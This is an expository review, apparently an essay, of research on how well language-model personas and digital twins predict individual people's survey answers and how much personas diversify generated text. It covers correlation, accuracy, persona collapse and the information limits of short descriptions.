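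If the twins' answers varied more, they would look more like a population's but would be worse at predicting individuals. If a set of predictions has a correlation of r with people's answers, the squared error is smallest when the predictions have r times the spread of the answers. With a correlation of about 0.2, the best predictions would be a fifth as spread out as the human answers. The twins' answers in the mega-study had a median spread ratio of 0.63, about three times that. This is a rough calculation, because the correlation and the spread ratio each summarize many different questions. But it suggests that the twins vary too little to pass for a population and too much to predict individuals well. Much of the variety that the record adds therefore doesn't match how people actually differ, which helps to explain why 500 answers improved accuracy so little.

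### Better ranking without better accuracy

The gap between correlation and accuracy is clearest in one of the 19 studies. Participants wrote for two minutes about an event in their lives, then rated statements such as "I feel in control of my life" on a seven-point scale, which gave a score for lack of control. When the digital twins were given only demographic facts, their scores had a correlation of 0.105 with people's own. With the full record, the correlation rose to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

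Peng and colleagues explain this with two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full-record twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, so the two sets are equally accurate, but only the full-record answers show which person feels less in control.

The full-record twins would be far better for choosing which hundred people to invite to a workshop for those who feel least in control. They are almost no better for estimating how a particular person feels, unless enough people answer the real question to show that the twins' answers are a point too high.

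The correlation may have jumped because the record contains answers that bear on the question. One personality item, for instance, is whether people see themselves as someone who "is depressed, blue". Zhang and Ma found something similar when they had twins predict answers to a personality test. The answers most closely related to the trait worked nearly as well as the full record, while demographic facts alone did much worse. For most of the 164 outcomes, the record probably contained no such closely related answers.

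### Where the twins did better

The twins predicted human responses better than chance. The correlation between twins and humans was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and statistically significant for 97 after correcting for the number of tests. Random guessing would produce a negative correlation for about half the outcomes.

The record also limits what any method could achieve. For 106 outcomes with enough participants, the researchers trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning model, on the same records plus other participants' answers to the question. Even when trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins had seen no human answers to the question, but they matched the correlation XGBoost reached with about 180 people, which makes them useful to a researcher who has no data yet. Their accuracy only matched that of XGBoost trained on about 75 people.

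The researchers labeled each outcome and ran a regression on the correlations to find out which subjects the twins did better on. Correlations were higher for questions about thinking skills, technology, conflict, helping others and personality. They were lower when one answer was more socially acceptable and when participants had to judge something as good or bad.

They were also lower for political questions, which is surprising given how well models predict policy views in other data. This is probably because the "political" label covers different kinds of questions. Only 12 outcomes had this label, and they included judgments of people who donate to both parties. Knowing that someone is a Republican helps predict their view of a tax cut, but it helps much less in predicting whether they would mind such a donor. The regression also adjusts for the other labels, so its result for politics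 doesn't describe political questions as a whole.

In some studies, the twins matched people well as a group but poorly as individuals. When asked about online advertising, they ranked practices from least to most invasive in much the same order as people did, but how strongly a person felt about their privacy had almost no correlation with how strongly their twin did. A company could use such answers to learn which practice annoys customers most, but not which customers are annoyed.

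Accuracy also depended on the person, and tended to be higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training data represent such people better. The political and religious pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that a twin that stays near a middling default will be more accurate for people near the middle. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* supports this reading. Its personas did best, with a score of about 0.75, on questions where people differ little and for respondents with common patterns of answers. The score fell as the questions became more divisive and the respondents more unusual. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that in Pew's tests, digital twins were especially error-prone for some groups, including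 Republicans and Black adults.

These patterns make personas less useful for imitating a specific person. A persona seems to work best for someone who answers like most other people, and the model's default answer would often have been good enough for that person.

### Personal facts and behavior in experiments

All the evidence so far comes from questionnaires, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested whether facts about a person help predict what that person does in a psychology experiment. They assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. Participants gambled, played economic games, learned which of several options paid best, or judged whether strings of letters were English words.

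Each entry is a written transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, everything they saw and every choice they made. In the paper's example, a participant accepts "bloodshed" as a word but rejects "seaplane". A good model of this person has to predict the mistake as well as the correct answers.

The researchers scored a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the person's actual response, so lower scores are better. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. For the persona test, they began each transcript with a short interview in which an interviewer asks for the participant's age, for example, and the participant gives it. The interview also covered gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where these were available.

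These facts made almost no difference. The change in the score ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations depending on the model, with positive numbers meaning the persona helped. By convention, even 0.2 counts as a small effect. The result was the same for base models and models trained to follow instructions, although post-training made predictions worse overall. It was also the same in experiments on development, where the facts should have been useful because children, teenagers and adults are known to behave differently.

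This null result is limited by the test's design, because the model has the previous 49 choices as input when it predicts someone's fiftieth. If a participant has taken the risky gamble nearly every time, knowing their age can improve the prediction very little. The test therefore shows that a few facts about a person add nothing to a record of their recent choices, but the facts might still be useful without that record. For imitation, the result suggests that a few lines of behavior can make the description redundant.

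### Older and newer models

The mega-study's main results come from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did significantly better. Setting GPT-4.1's temperature to 0 helped most, raising the correlation to 0.232 and the accuracy to 0.752. The Psych-201 persona test used open models from families such as Llama and Qwen.

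These results may be out of date, since OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 and Google to Gemini 4 by late 2026. Studies of models released in between suggest uneven progress. Wang and colleagues had six models predict how 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans rate the two parties and how they think the other side rates them, then compared older and newer versions within each model family. Between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4, the error in the average results fell from 44.8 to 23.3 points, but the average correlation across people only rose from 0.190 to 0.222. Between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, the error also fell, but the correlation dropped slightly, from 0.195 to 0.187. Only the Llama models improved a lot at telling people apart, with the correlation rising from a near-zero 0.017 to 0.111.

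Zhang and Ma found a similar split in their tests on Twin-2K-500. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 effects that the dataset's human participants showed in experiments on bias, while the five other models reproduced between 5 and 7. But accuracy ranged only from 67.8 to 72.0 percent across all six models, about the same as for the original twins from 2025. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce.

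The newest model family with a comparable result is GPT-6. A version of GPT-6 Luna was among the decision models that forecast the answers of Lithuanian employees. Those models' correlations of 0.10 to 0.19 are no better than GPT-4.1's in the mega-study, but the models had only 11 facts about each person. None of these studies gave a full personal record to one of the strongest models of late 2026. Such a model might use the record better, and XGBoost's results suggest some room for improvement. So far, though, newer models have improved more at predicting average answers than at predicting how individuals' answers differ.

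## How much a persona changes written text

A persona can affect written text in more ways than it can affect a survey answer. If the nurse from Ohio and the teacher from Texas both choose "very worried", their answers are identical, but if each writes a paragraph about the climate, the paragraphs will almost certainly differ. Two paragraphs written as the nurse would almost certainly differ too, because the model picks its words partly at random. Researchers therefore have to measure how different the texts are and how much of that difference comes from the persona.

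### Measuring similarity between texts

The compression ratio takes less computation than the other measures. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with short references to earlier ones. Researchers join all the texts into one file and divide its original size by its compressed size, so a higher ratio means more repetition. They can also replace each word with its part of speech before compressing the file, to detect repeated sentence patterns.

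Other measures count word sequences. N-gram diversity divides the number of distinct sequences by the total number for each length from one to four words, then adds up the four fractions. Self-repetition is based on how many other texts contain a text's four-word sequences. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares such measures on news summaries and warns that longer texts tend to look more repetitive, so scores are comparable only between texts of similar length.

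Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists is close to 1 if the texts have similar content. The values depend on the model, so 0.8 in one study may not be equivalent to 0.8 in another.

None of these measures shows where the variation comes from. For that, researchers generate several texts per persona and calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variation that lies between personas:

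ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) × MS_within)

MS_between reflects how far apart the personas' averages are, MS_within reflects how much the texts of a single persona differ, and k is the number of texts per persona. Suppose a model writes three paragraphs as the nurse, with 2, 3 and 4 hedges such as "maybe", and three as the teacher, with 6, 7 and 8. The ICC is 0.88. If the nurse's paragraphs instead have 2, 5 and 8 hedges and the teacher's have 3, 6 and 9, the six paragraphs vary more overall, but the ICC is below zero, so there is no sign that the persona affects hedging.

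### A detailed persona and its first clause

In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested whether more detailed personas lead to more varied text. They took 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 detailed personas, such as "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers". They also made a short version of each persona by keeping only its first clause, such as "a PR manager". The models answered every prompt as every persona, in both versions, and also without a persona.

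The table shows results for the two largest models. Lower scores mean less repetition.

| Model | Measure | No persona | One clause | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Compression ratio | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Self-repetition | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Compression ratio | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Self-repetition | 1.89 | 2.39 | 2.50 |

Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas make the wording more varied, especially in larger models, but that adding detail to the persona has no noticeable further effect. The result for detail is clear, but the result for model size is less so, because the compression ratio fell with personas in all four models they tested, including two small ones. Self-repetition also fell in DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, but rose in the three Llama models.

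These scores are also a weak test of whether personas sound alike. Each score covers 100 responses to 100 different prompts, so much of the variety comes from the prompts. When the researchers added a word limit based on the length of the human responses, DeepSeek-V3 was more varied than the human writers by this measure even without a persona, with a compression ratio of 2.29 compared with their 2.51.

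Comparing responses to the same prompt is more informative. The average embedding similarity between DeepSeek-V3's responses to the detailed and one-clause versions was 0.79. Similarity tended to be higher for longer prompts (correlation 0.36), which the researchers take to mean that detailed instructions override the persona. That is plausible, although a longer prompt also gives both responses more material to share. The study doesn't report the similarity between responses to two unrelated personas, so it is hard to judge how high 0.79 is.

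The printed examples show that a persona's effect varies by prompt, which the averages hide. When asked for the best day trips near San Francisco, Llama-3.3-70B recommended Palm Springs, at the other end of California, whether it had no persona or wrote as a PR manager or as the PR manager for influencers. Only the framing changed. Another prompt asked what the writer would do with an alien gift for solving any problem on Earth. Without a persona, DeepSeek-V3 said it would cure diseases and end hunger. As "an academic" it would submit its findings to peer review, and as an academic who specializes in historical clothing it would reform the textile industry. In that case the added detail changed the whole idea, which a measure of repeated wording can easily miss.

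### Persona collapse

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "persona collapse" for cases where a model receives many different personas that should lead to different behavior, but the differences disappear. Collapse is a property of a whole simulated population. Each answer may suit its persona well enough, but together the answers vary far less than people's do.

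The researchers drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, social class, hobbies and personality traits. They discarded 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models then played the remaining 1,144 personas. Four were general-purpose models from the Llama and Qwen families, and four were built for role-play. For each persona, the models filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions.

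The table gives the results for the introductions. The ICC is an average over seven features, such as length, hedging and emotional words. The attribute column shows the average share of introductions that state the persona's gender, country, politics, age or class.

| Model | ICC | Attributes stated | Unique opening sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 62% | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.41 | 66% | 75% |
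| Qwen3-32B | 0.34 | 69% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 60% | 72% |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.28 | 53% | 74% |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.23 | 41% | 94% |
| HER-32B | 0.22 | 65% | 93% |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.17 | 38% | 96% |

In every model except Qwen3-4B, most of the variation was between introductions by the same persona. The models with the most varied openings also had the lowest ICCs, so their variety had little to do with the persona. MiniMax-M2-Her often acted out a scene instead of describing the persona. In one introduction, a farmer glances up and goes back to counting seedlings. Qwen3-4B's personas were the most consistent, but its introductions relied on a template, and about one in seven began with the same sentence apart from names and numbers.

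Even when the openings vary, the rest of the text can follow a template. Llama-3.1-8B's introductions followed the same eleven steps in the same order, from a greeting, name and age to religion, moral principles and a closing line. Introductions for a 62-year-old electrician in France and a young teacher in Brazil would give different facts in the same order.

Some caution is needed in interpreting the ICCs. The seven features measure style, so two introductions can tell the same life story and still count as different. There were also no human introductions for comparison, and a real person asked to introduce herself three times would vary too.

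Gender appeared in 89 percent of the introductions, country in 86 percent, politics in 57 percent, age in 30 percent and social class in 23 percent. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models keep the visible labels and drop the rest. The figure for gender may be inflated, because the keywords for men include "he" followed by a space, which a simple text search would also find in "the". Few people mention their social class when introducing themselves, so leaving it out may be realistic.

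The researchers did have human data for the personality questionnaire, from Twin-2K-500. They treated each person's 44 answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space and compared the simulated points with the human points on three measures. Coverage is the share of human points with a simulated point nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close that person's human neighbors are. Uniformity measures how clumped the points are, with values near 0.5 for a random scatter and near 1 for tight clusters. Complexity estimates how many independent dimensions the points vary along.

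The human answers scored 0.57 on uniformity, where a higher score means more clumping, and 14.4 on complexity. Seven of the eight models clumped more, with uniformity scores of 0.65 to 0.91, and scored only 4.6 to 7.3 on complexity. Their coverage ranged from 0.16 to 0.80. The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 0.50 on uniformity and 22.3 on complexity, but its coverage was only 0.06. Its answers varied widely and were mostly unlike any human's. Adding more personas, up to 1,100, barely closed these gaps.

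Some of the clumping may come from the personas, which described each personality trait as low, neutral or high, while real people fall anywhere in between. But Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when the researchers gave it profiles of the Twin-2K-500 participants.

Whether the remaining differences follow the assigned attributes depends on the task. On the personality questionnaire they did, but most models exaggerated them. In all models except MiniMax-M2-Her, the correlation between the assigned trait levels and the resulting scores was between 0.80 and 0.94. Personas with a high level of a trait scored 4.1 to 13.7 standard deviations above those with a low level. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds are about 4 standard deviations apart by the same measure. Two models were close to that, and the other five were at 7.7 or more. The researchers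 instead compare the personas with groups of people, which usually differ by less than 0.5, but that comparison is too harsh because the personas were grouped by the trait itself.

On the moral dilemmas, an assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in any model's answers. The instruction to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer" may be part of the reason, since it could reasonably mean setting the persona's politics aside. The variety of answers also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option for 84 percent of the personality items but spread its dilemma answers across the scale more evenly than any other model. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality, but on 17 of the dilemmas it gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas.

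Further training on literary characters did not prevent collapse. Llama-3.1-8B had a coverage of 0.47, while CoSER-Llama-8B, the version trained on characters, had a coverage of 0.16. The study included none of the leading general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Where personas added variety

Azad and Baten (2026) did test models from those three companies in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, and found that personas can help a great deal. The models wrote very short stories, slogans for a new smartphone, and unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a tire. People had done the same tasks without AI.

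The researchers measured the average embedding similarity between two texts by different people, κ_H, and between two texts by the model, κ_A, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The human-relative diversity is then

ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H)

A value of 1 means that the model's texts are as varied as people's. The average similarity was about 0.60 between slogans by different people and 0.93 between slogans by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's slogans had less than a fifth of the human variety.

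The researchers then replaced the neutral prompt with 32 short personality profiles, one for each combination of two opposite levels on five traits. The table shows ρ before and after.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.372 → 0.616 | 0.486 → 0.699 | 0.446 → 0.724 |
| Object uses | 0.526 → 0.507 | 0.309 → 0.739 | 0.645 → 0.766 |
| Slogans | 0.179 → 0.927 | 0.673 → 0.960 | 0.660 → 0.926 |

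Variety increased in eight of the nine cases, and the slogans were almost as varied as human-written ones. Five trait words were enough to produce this increase, so a short persona can change what a model writes. But the profiles do not describe real people, and the study did not test whether two slogans from the same profile were more alike than slogans from different profiles. Some of the increase could come simply from using 32 different prompts instead of one.

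*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from the same persona with answers from different personas. Gemma-4-31B answered each open-ended question 50 times. Without a persona, the average similarity between two answers was 0.946. With randomly chosen personas it fell to 0.864, and answers from different personas were 0.068 further apart than answers from the same one. The researchers then used a search procedure to write personas as unlike each other as possible, which lowered the similarity to 0.798 and raised that gap to 0.126. By another measure, the 50 answers were equivalent to about 1.4 completely different answers without personas, 2.2 with random personas and 2.8 with the deliberately varied ones.

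The personas therefore had an effect, but 50 answers that amount to fewer than three distinct ones are still very repetitive. The most effective personas were the least typical, and Moon and colleagues note that the set that best represents a population doesn't necessarily produce the widest range of ideas. Someone who wants varied slogans should probably use strange personas, but a pollster can't, because a poll has to represent the population.

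Comparisons with human fiction give mixed results. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) had models write chapters using invented author biographies. The chapters were less alike than novels by people, but that comparison alone doesn't show how much the biographies contributed. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared ten models with human writers and found the models' stories more alike. Neither raising the temperature nor telling the models what to avoid made their stories much more varied.

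### Room for a viewpoint

A persona can affect two sentences of the same response differently. Da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, showed 50 photographs of city scenes to two models that accept images, Qwen3-VL and Gemma4. The models played 24 personas that combined gender, income, politics and personality, with 50 repetitions for each persona and image. Every response included a caption describing the scene, a few tags from a fixed list, and a sentence justifying how positive or negative the scene seemed.

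Qwen3-VL's captions had a similarity of 0.893 within the same persona and 0.872 between different personas, which is 2.3 percent lower.

| Output | Qwen3-VL | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Tags | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Justifications | 14.9% | 30.0% |

Income changed the justifications most and gender least. In a separate test without random sampling, the researchers changed only one persona's income from low to high. Qwen3-VL's caption was identical for 24 of the 50 images, but its justification changed for all 50.

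This comparison has a serious weakness, which da Silva and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt asked for a caption "written independently of your persona" and a justification in the persona's own voice, so the models may just have been following instructions. The justifications may also differ partly because they repeat words from the persona description. Even so, they did not differ much from the default. Qwen3-VL's justifications with a persona had a similarity of about 0.55 to those without one, and only slightly more, 0.56, to each other.

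Still, the result fits a pattern in the other studies. A persona seems to change text more when people with different lives or values could reasonably give different responses. This is true of deciding how to use an alien gift or judging whether a street looks neglected, but not of listing what is visible in a photograph. Moon and colleagues also tested a task that leaves little room for a viewpoint, naming ten nouns as unrelated as possible. The model scored 89.13 without a persona and 89.15 with random ones.

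The wording of the prompt may partly explain why the effects differ in size. Azad and Baten told the models to let the personality influence their creative choices, and found large effects. The instructions for the captions and the moral dilemmas discouraged this kind of influence, and the effects were small. None of these studies kept the task the same and changed only this instruction, which would be a fair test.

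Models also don't always use the room a task leaves for a viewpoint. On the object-uses task, the same 32 profiles more than doubled the variety of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers but had no effect on GPT-5.4's. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports a similar failure when simulated characters each picked one option from a list. Their choices were most uniform when one option looked like the only rational one, as the distinction would predict, but they also converged on matters of taste. On a question about food preferences, 96 percent of the characters chose the same option.

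## What a short description leaves out

Some of the sameness in simulated answers would remain even if the model were perfect. People who fit the same short description answer most questions differently, but the model receives the same prompt for all of them, and that prompt leaves out whatever makes their answers differ. For example, a better model can infer more from the description "a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio", but it can't infer that her basement flooded twice.

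Information theory has a standard inequality for this. Let Y be a person's answer, X the description and Ŷ the model's output, and let I be mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; X)

If a description is a model's only source of information about a person, the output can't contain more information about that person's answer than the description does, whatever the model's size. Similarly, *Personas Are Not People* (2026) proves that a fixed persona written from only someone's general identity and demographics can convey at most a small amount of the behavior specific to both the person and the situation. This result doesn't apply if the writer used records of how the person behaved in different situations.

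The mathematics is not in much doubt, so the argument depends mainly on how much people with the same description really differ.

### How much people with the same description differ

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) gives an early estimate of how much people's characteristics explain their ratings of texts. Hu and Collier used ten datasets of such ratings, for example of how toxic a tweet is or how polite an email is. They fitted a regression to each dataset and found that the raters' characteristics explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variance in ratings. These characteristics were mostly demographic, though some datasets included attitudes or habits.

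Some of the variance comes from the texts, since almost anyone would rate an insult as more toxic than a weather report. But even with the differences between texts removed, the raters' characteristics explain less than 15 percent of the remaining variance in every dataset.

Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline because it adds up the effect of each characteristic and ignores combinations. For example, age might matter for nurses but not for teachers. Suchecki and Florès tested for combinations in their European data, and a more flexible method did only slightly better when it allowed for them. Their 31 attributes explained an average of 19 percent of the variance in people's attitudes, ranging from 9 to 27 percent depending on the question.

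*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared people who had the same description. The descriptions were about 60 words long and came from World Values Survey records. They gave the person's age, sex, country and religion, along with how traditional, trusting and socially active the person was. Ziaei grouped respondents who were in the same decade of age and whose descriptions were otherwise identical, then measured how much the answers varied within each group. The descriptions explained roughly a tenth of the variance within a country. For the importance of family, on which nearly everyone agrees, they explained less than 1 percent. The highest figure was about 22 percent, for whether homosexuality is justifiable, but it is inflated because one of the values in the description was partly calculated from the answer to this question.

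*Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) compared pairs of Americans with the same demographics in Pew surveys. Agreement within pairs was around 0.4 to 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This sounds higher than the other results partly because some answers are popular with almost everyone, so any two Americans would agree to some extent.

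Some of the unexplained variance is noise, which no description could predict. But most of the variance around the item means was stable in the repeated answers that Ahn and colleagues analyzed. Suchecki and Florès did not have repeated answers, so they calculated what would follow from different amounts of noise. Their 31 attributes would explain only 38 percent of the remaining variance even if half the variance in people's answers were noise.

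### The best possible prediction

If a description explains a tenth of the variance, it is possible to calculate how well a perfect model would do. The law of total variance splits the variance of people's answers into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first part is how much the average answer differs between descriptions. The second is how much people with the same description differ from each other, averaged over descriptions.

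Suppose a population is half nurses and half teachers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the nurses' average worry about the climate is 58 and the teachers' is 42. The standard deviation of all the answers is 25, so the total variance is 625. Each group's average is 8 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance between the groups is 8², or 64. A description that gives only a person's occupation therefore explains about 10 percent of the variance, and the other 90 percent lies within the two groups.

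Given only the description, even a perfect model can do no better, measured by squared error, than to predict 58 for every nurse and 42 for every teacher. These predictions have a standard deviation of 8, which is 0.32 of the standard deviation of people's answers. Their correlation with those answers is also 0.32, the square root of 0.10. The mean squared error is still 0.9 of the variance in people's answers, because the differences within each group remain. The typical error is 23.7 points, compared with 25 when predicting 50 for everybody.

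A model could instead draw each answer at random from the group's real distribution, so that every simulated nurse gives an answer that some real nurse would give. The simulated answers then vary as much as real ones. But a simulated nurse and her real counterpart share only their group's average, so the correlation between simulated and real answers falls to 0.10. The squared error doubles to 1.8 because both answers now vary around that average. The typical error is 33.5 points, which is worse than predicting 50 for everybody.

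The table gives the same calculation for three descriptions, with errors as shares of the human variance. The first description explains 10 percent of the variance, the second 19 percent, as the 31 attributes did, and the third 72 percent.

| Variance explained | Best guess: spread and correlation | Best guess: squared error | Random draw: correlation | Random draw: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
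| 10% | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| 19% | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.62 |
| 72% | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The random draws vary as much as real people do in all three rows, but they predict individuals less accurately than the overall average does unless the description explains more than half the variance. A researcher with a short description therefore has to choose between realistic variety and accuracy about each person.

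The same conflict exists in image restoration, where software has to guess the details missing from a blurred photograph. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) shows that the guesses with the smallest error generally don't have the statistics of real images. Picking at random from the plausible originals produces images that do, but with a larger error.

*A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) points out that the spread can often be restored with less error than random draws produce. In the example, a model could exaggerate the difference between the groups and predict 75 for every nurse and 25 for every teacher. The standard deviation would then be 25, the same as the human one, and the squared error would be 1.36, compared with 1.8 for random draws. But all nurses would still give the same answer, and the two groups would look far more different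 than they are. A spread ratio of 1 therefore doesn't show that a model has captured the variety within a group.

### Which attributes help

By the same argument, adding an attribute to a persona can improve a prediction only if people disagree about the question and the attribute is related to how they disagree.

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested both conditions. They used two surveys from the United States, two from Germany, and six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. From each survey they chose ten questions on which people largely agreed and ten on which they were most divided. Nearly all Germans, for example, say stealing is not justifiable, while Americans are deeply split on whether same-sex relations are wrong.

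For each question, the researchers gave the models five other facts about every respondent. They compared six ways of choosing these facts. One picked the facts that correlated most strongly with the answers in the survey, and another picked the survey questions with the most similar wording. Two others prompted the model to list the information needed. They then compared the predicted distribution of answers with the human one.

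The models did better on the divisive questions than on the others when they were given personas, and worse when they weren't. Choosing facts by correlation worked best, ahead of both methods that relied on the model's own judgment. The smallest models were also inconsistent, naming the same fact as one of the five most important in only about 15 percent of repeated attempts.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. For the condition without personas, the researchers sent the same prompt thousands of times, which tends to produce a narrow set of answers and so a poor match on divisive questions, so almost any set of varied prompts might have helped. The advantage of correlated facts is more convincing, because most of the other methods also gave the models varied prompts. Still, the researchers scored only the distributions of answers, so the study doesn't show whether the models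 predicted individual respondents' answers correctly. Choosing facts by correlation also requires human answers to the target question.

Hu and Collier did score individual predictions. They added raters' characteristics to the prompts of six models, including GPT-4, on four of the datasets. On average, this changed the share of variance the models explained by −2 to +6 percentage points, depending on the dataset. In a further test on two datasets, the persona helped most with texts on which raters often disagreed, but by small amounts. This fits the calculation above. If a description explains little of the variance, the best prediction for a particular person is usually close to the average, so a persona may justify changing a rating from 3 to 4 but rarely from 0 to 4.

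Adding attributes to a persona can make a real model's predictions worse, although an ideal model would ignore the ones that don't help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of five to nine demographic attributes on five rating tasks, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Agreement with the human raters was usually highest with one to three attributes and lower with all of them. When rating toxicity, for example, Mistral-7B's agreement score was 0.276 without a persona and 0.323 with only the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes.

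The comparison somewhat favors shorter descriptions. There are 28 ways to choose two attributes out of eight but only one way to use all eight, so the best pair is more likely to score well by luck. This can't be the whole explanation, because there are even more ways to choose four attributes, and scores usually peaked with fewer than four. Irrelevant details may affect larger models less. But if a longer list makes a model's predictions worse, the cause is how the model uses the list, since the longer list still includes the information in the shorter one.

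### Short descriptions that are informative

A description's length is a poor measure of how much it can convey. Like the earlier prompt about Muhammad Ali, "Write this email as Jane Austen would" only has to identify a person, because the information about how she wrote is already in the model's weights. Fröhling and colleagues note that persona prompting in general relies on descriptions activating knowledge the model already has. The description of the nurse activates knowledge about nurses as a group, while Austen's name activates knowledge about one particular writer.

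A famous author is a narrow exception to the argument, which assumes that the model has no information about the person beyond the description. The nurse's full name and address would also identify exactly one person, but if the training data contains nothing by or about her, they would add only what names and addresses suggest about people in general. Even for Austen, the model has much less evidence for predicting her answer to a question about data centers.

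A description can also be unique without being very informative. Five attributes with four possible values each divide people into 1,024 types, so with about 260 million adults in the United States, each type would contain about a quarter of a million people on average. By contrast, the 21 questions about values in Suchecki and Florès's profiles, with six possible answers each, allow more combinations than there are people on Earth, so hardly any two respondents can have had the same profile. Yet the profiles explained only 19 percent of the variance, so a profile that fits only one person may still do little to predict her trust in strangers.

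A single fact about a person can settle a closely related question. If you know that someone is vegan, you can predict how often they eat beef. In Hu and Collier's analysis, characteristics that included political attitudes explained 72 percent of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Hu and Collier also had models predict answers to 21 questions from the same survey, and the models did well on questions where people's characteristics were informative. The best model recovered about 81 percent of the variance that a regression could explain. No model did better than the regression, and where the regression explained less than 10 percent of the variance, the models often explained almost none. This fits the earlier finding that models predict people's policy views much better than their other answers.

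Hwang and colleagues give an example of two people whom a model can't tell apart from their demographics alone. Both are Asian women and political independents, and both were asked how important it is for gun owners with children at home to keep their guns unloaded. The model predicted "important but not essential" for both, but one had answered "essential". Random sampling might have produced two different answers, but it would have been just as likely to swap them. The model got both right when it was also given some of their earlier opinions about guns, which were also short but differed between the two women. One of these opinions was about whether violent video games contribute to gun violence.

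### What the limit does not explain

Some similarity between the outputs of different personas is correct. If nurses average 58 on some measure and teachers average 42, a model should predict those values rather than exaggerate the difference to 90 and 10. A user who expects very different answers from two short descriptions may be expecting more than the descriptions justify.

A model can still give varied answers when a description leaves out information. If it sampled correctly, fifty simulated nurses would give the same range of answers as fifty real nurses, but the description wouldn't be enough to predict which nurse gives which answer.

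Real models vary their answers less than a correct sampler would. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 profiles, and in 58 percent of cases all three answers were identical. The variance between repeated answers was only 12 percent of the variance that the profile leaves unexplained among real people. Differences between profiles were too large. Profiles accounted for 2.4 times as much variance in GPT-5-mini's answers as in people's, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The models behaved more like the one that predicts 75 for every nurse than like a cautious guesser or a correct sampler.

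Some models' answers vary even less than the best guesses would. Ziaei calculated that perfect best guesses for Nigerian respondents would have 0.31 of the human spread, but a model fine-tuned on World Values Survey answers had only 0.11. For Ethiopia the figures were 0.38 and 0.16. For Britain, though, the model had 0.87, compared with 0.35 for perfect best guesses. Missing information alone would not put the model so far below the best guesses in some countries and so far above them in others.

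What a short description leaves out explains even less of the sameness in prose. A prediction on a scale can be an average, but emails can't be averaged, so the model has to write a particular one. If it chose from all the emails that 45-year-old nurses in Ohio might write, fifty attempts would differ from each other in their openings, news and moods, though they would probably not sound like the specific nurse being imitated.

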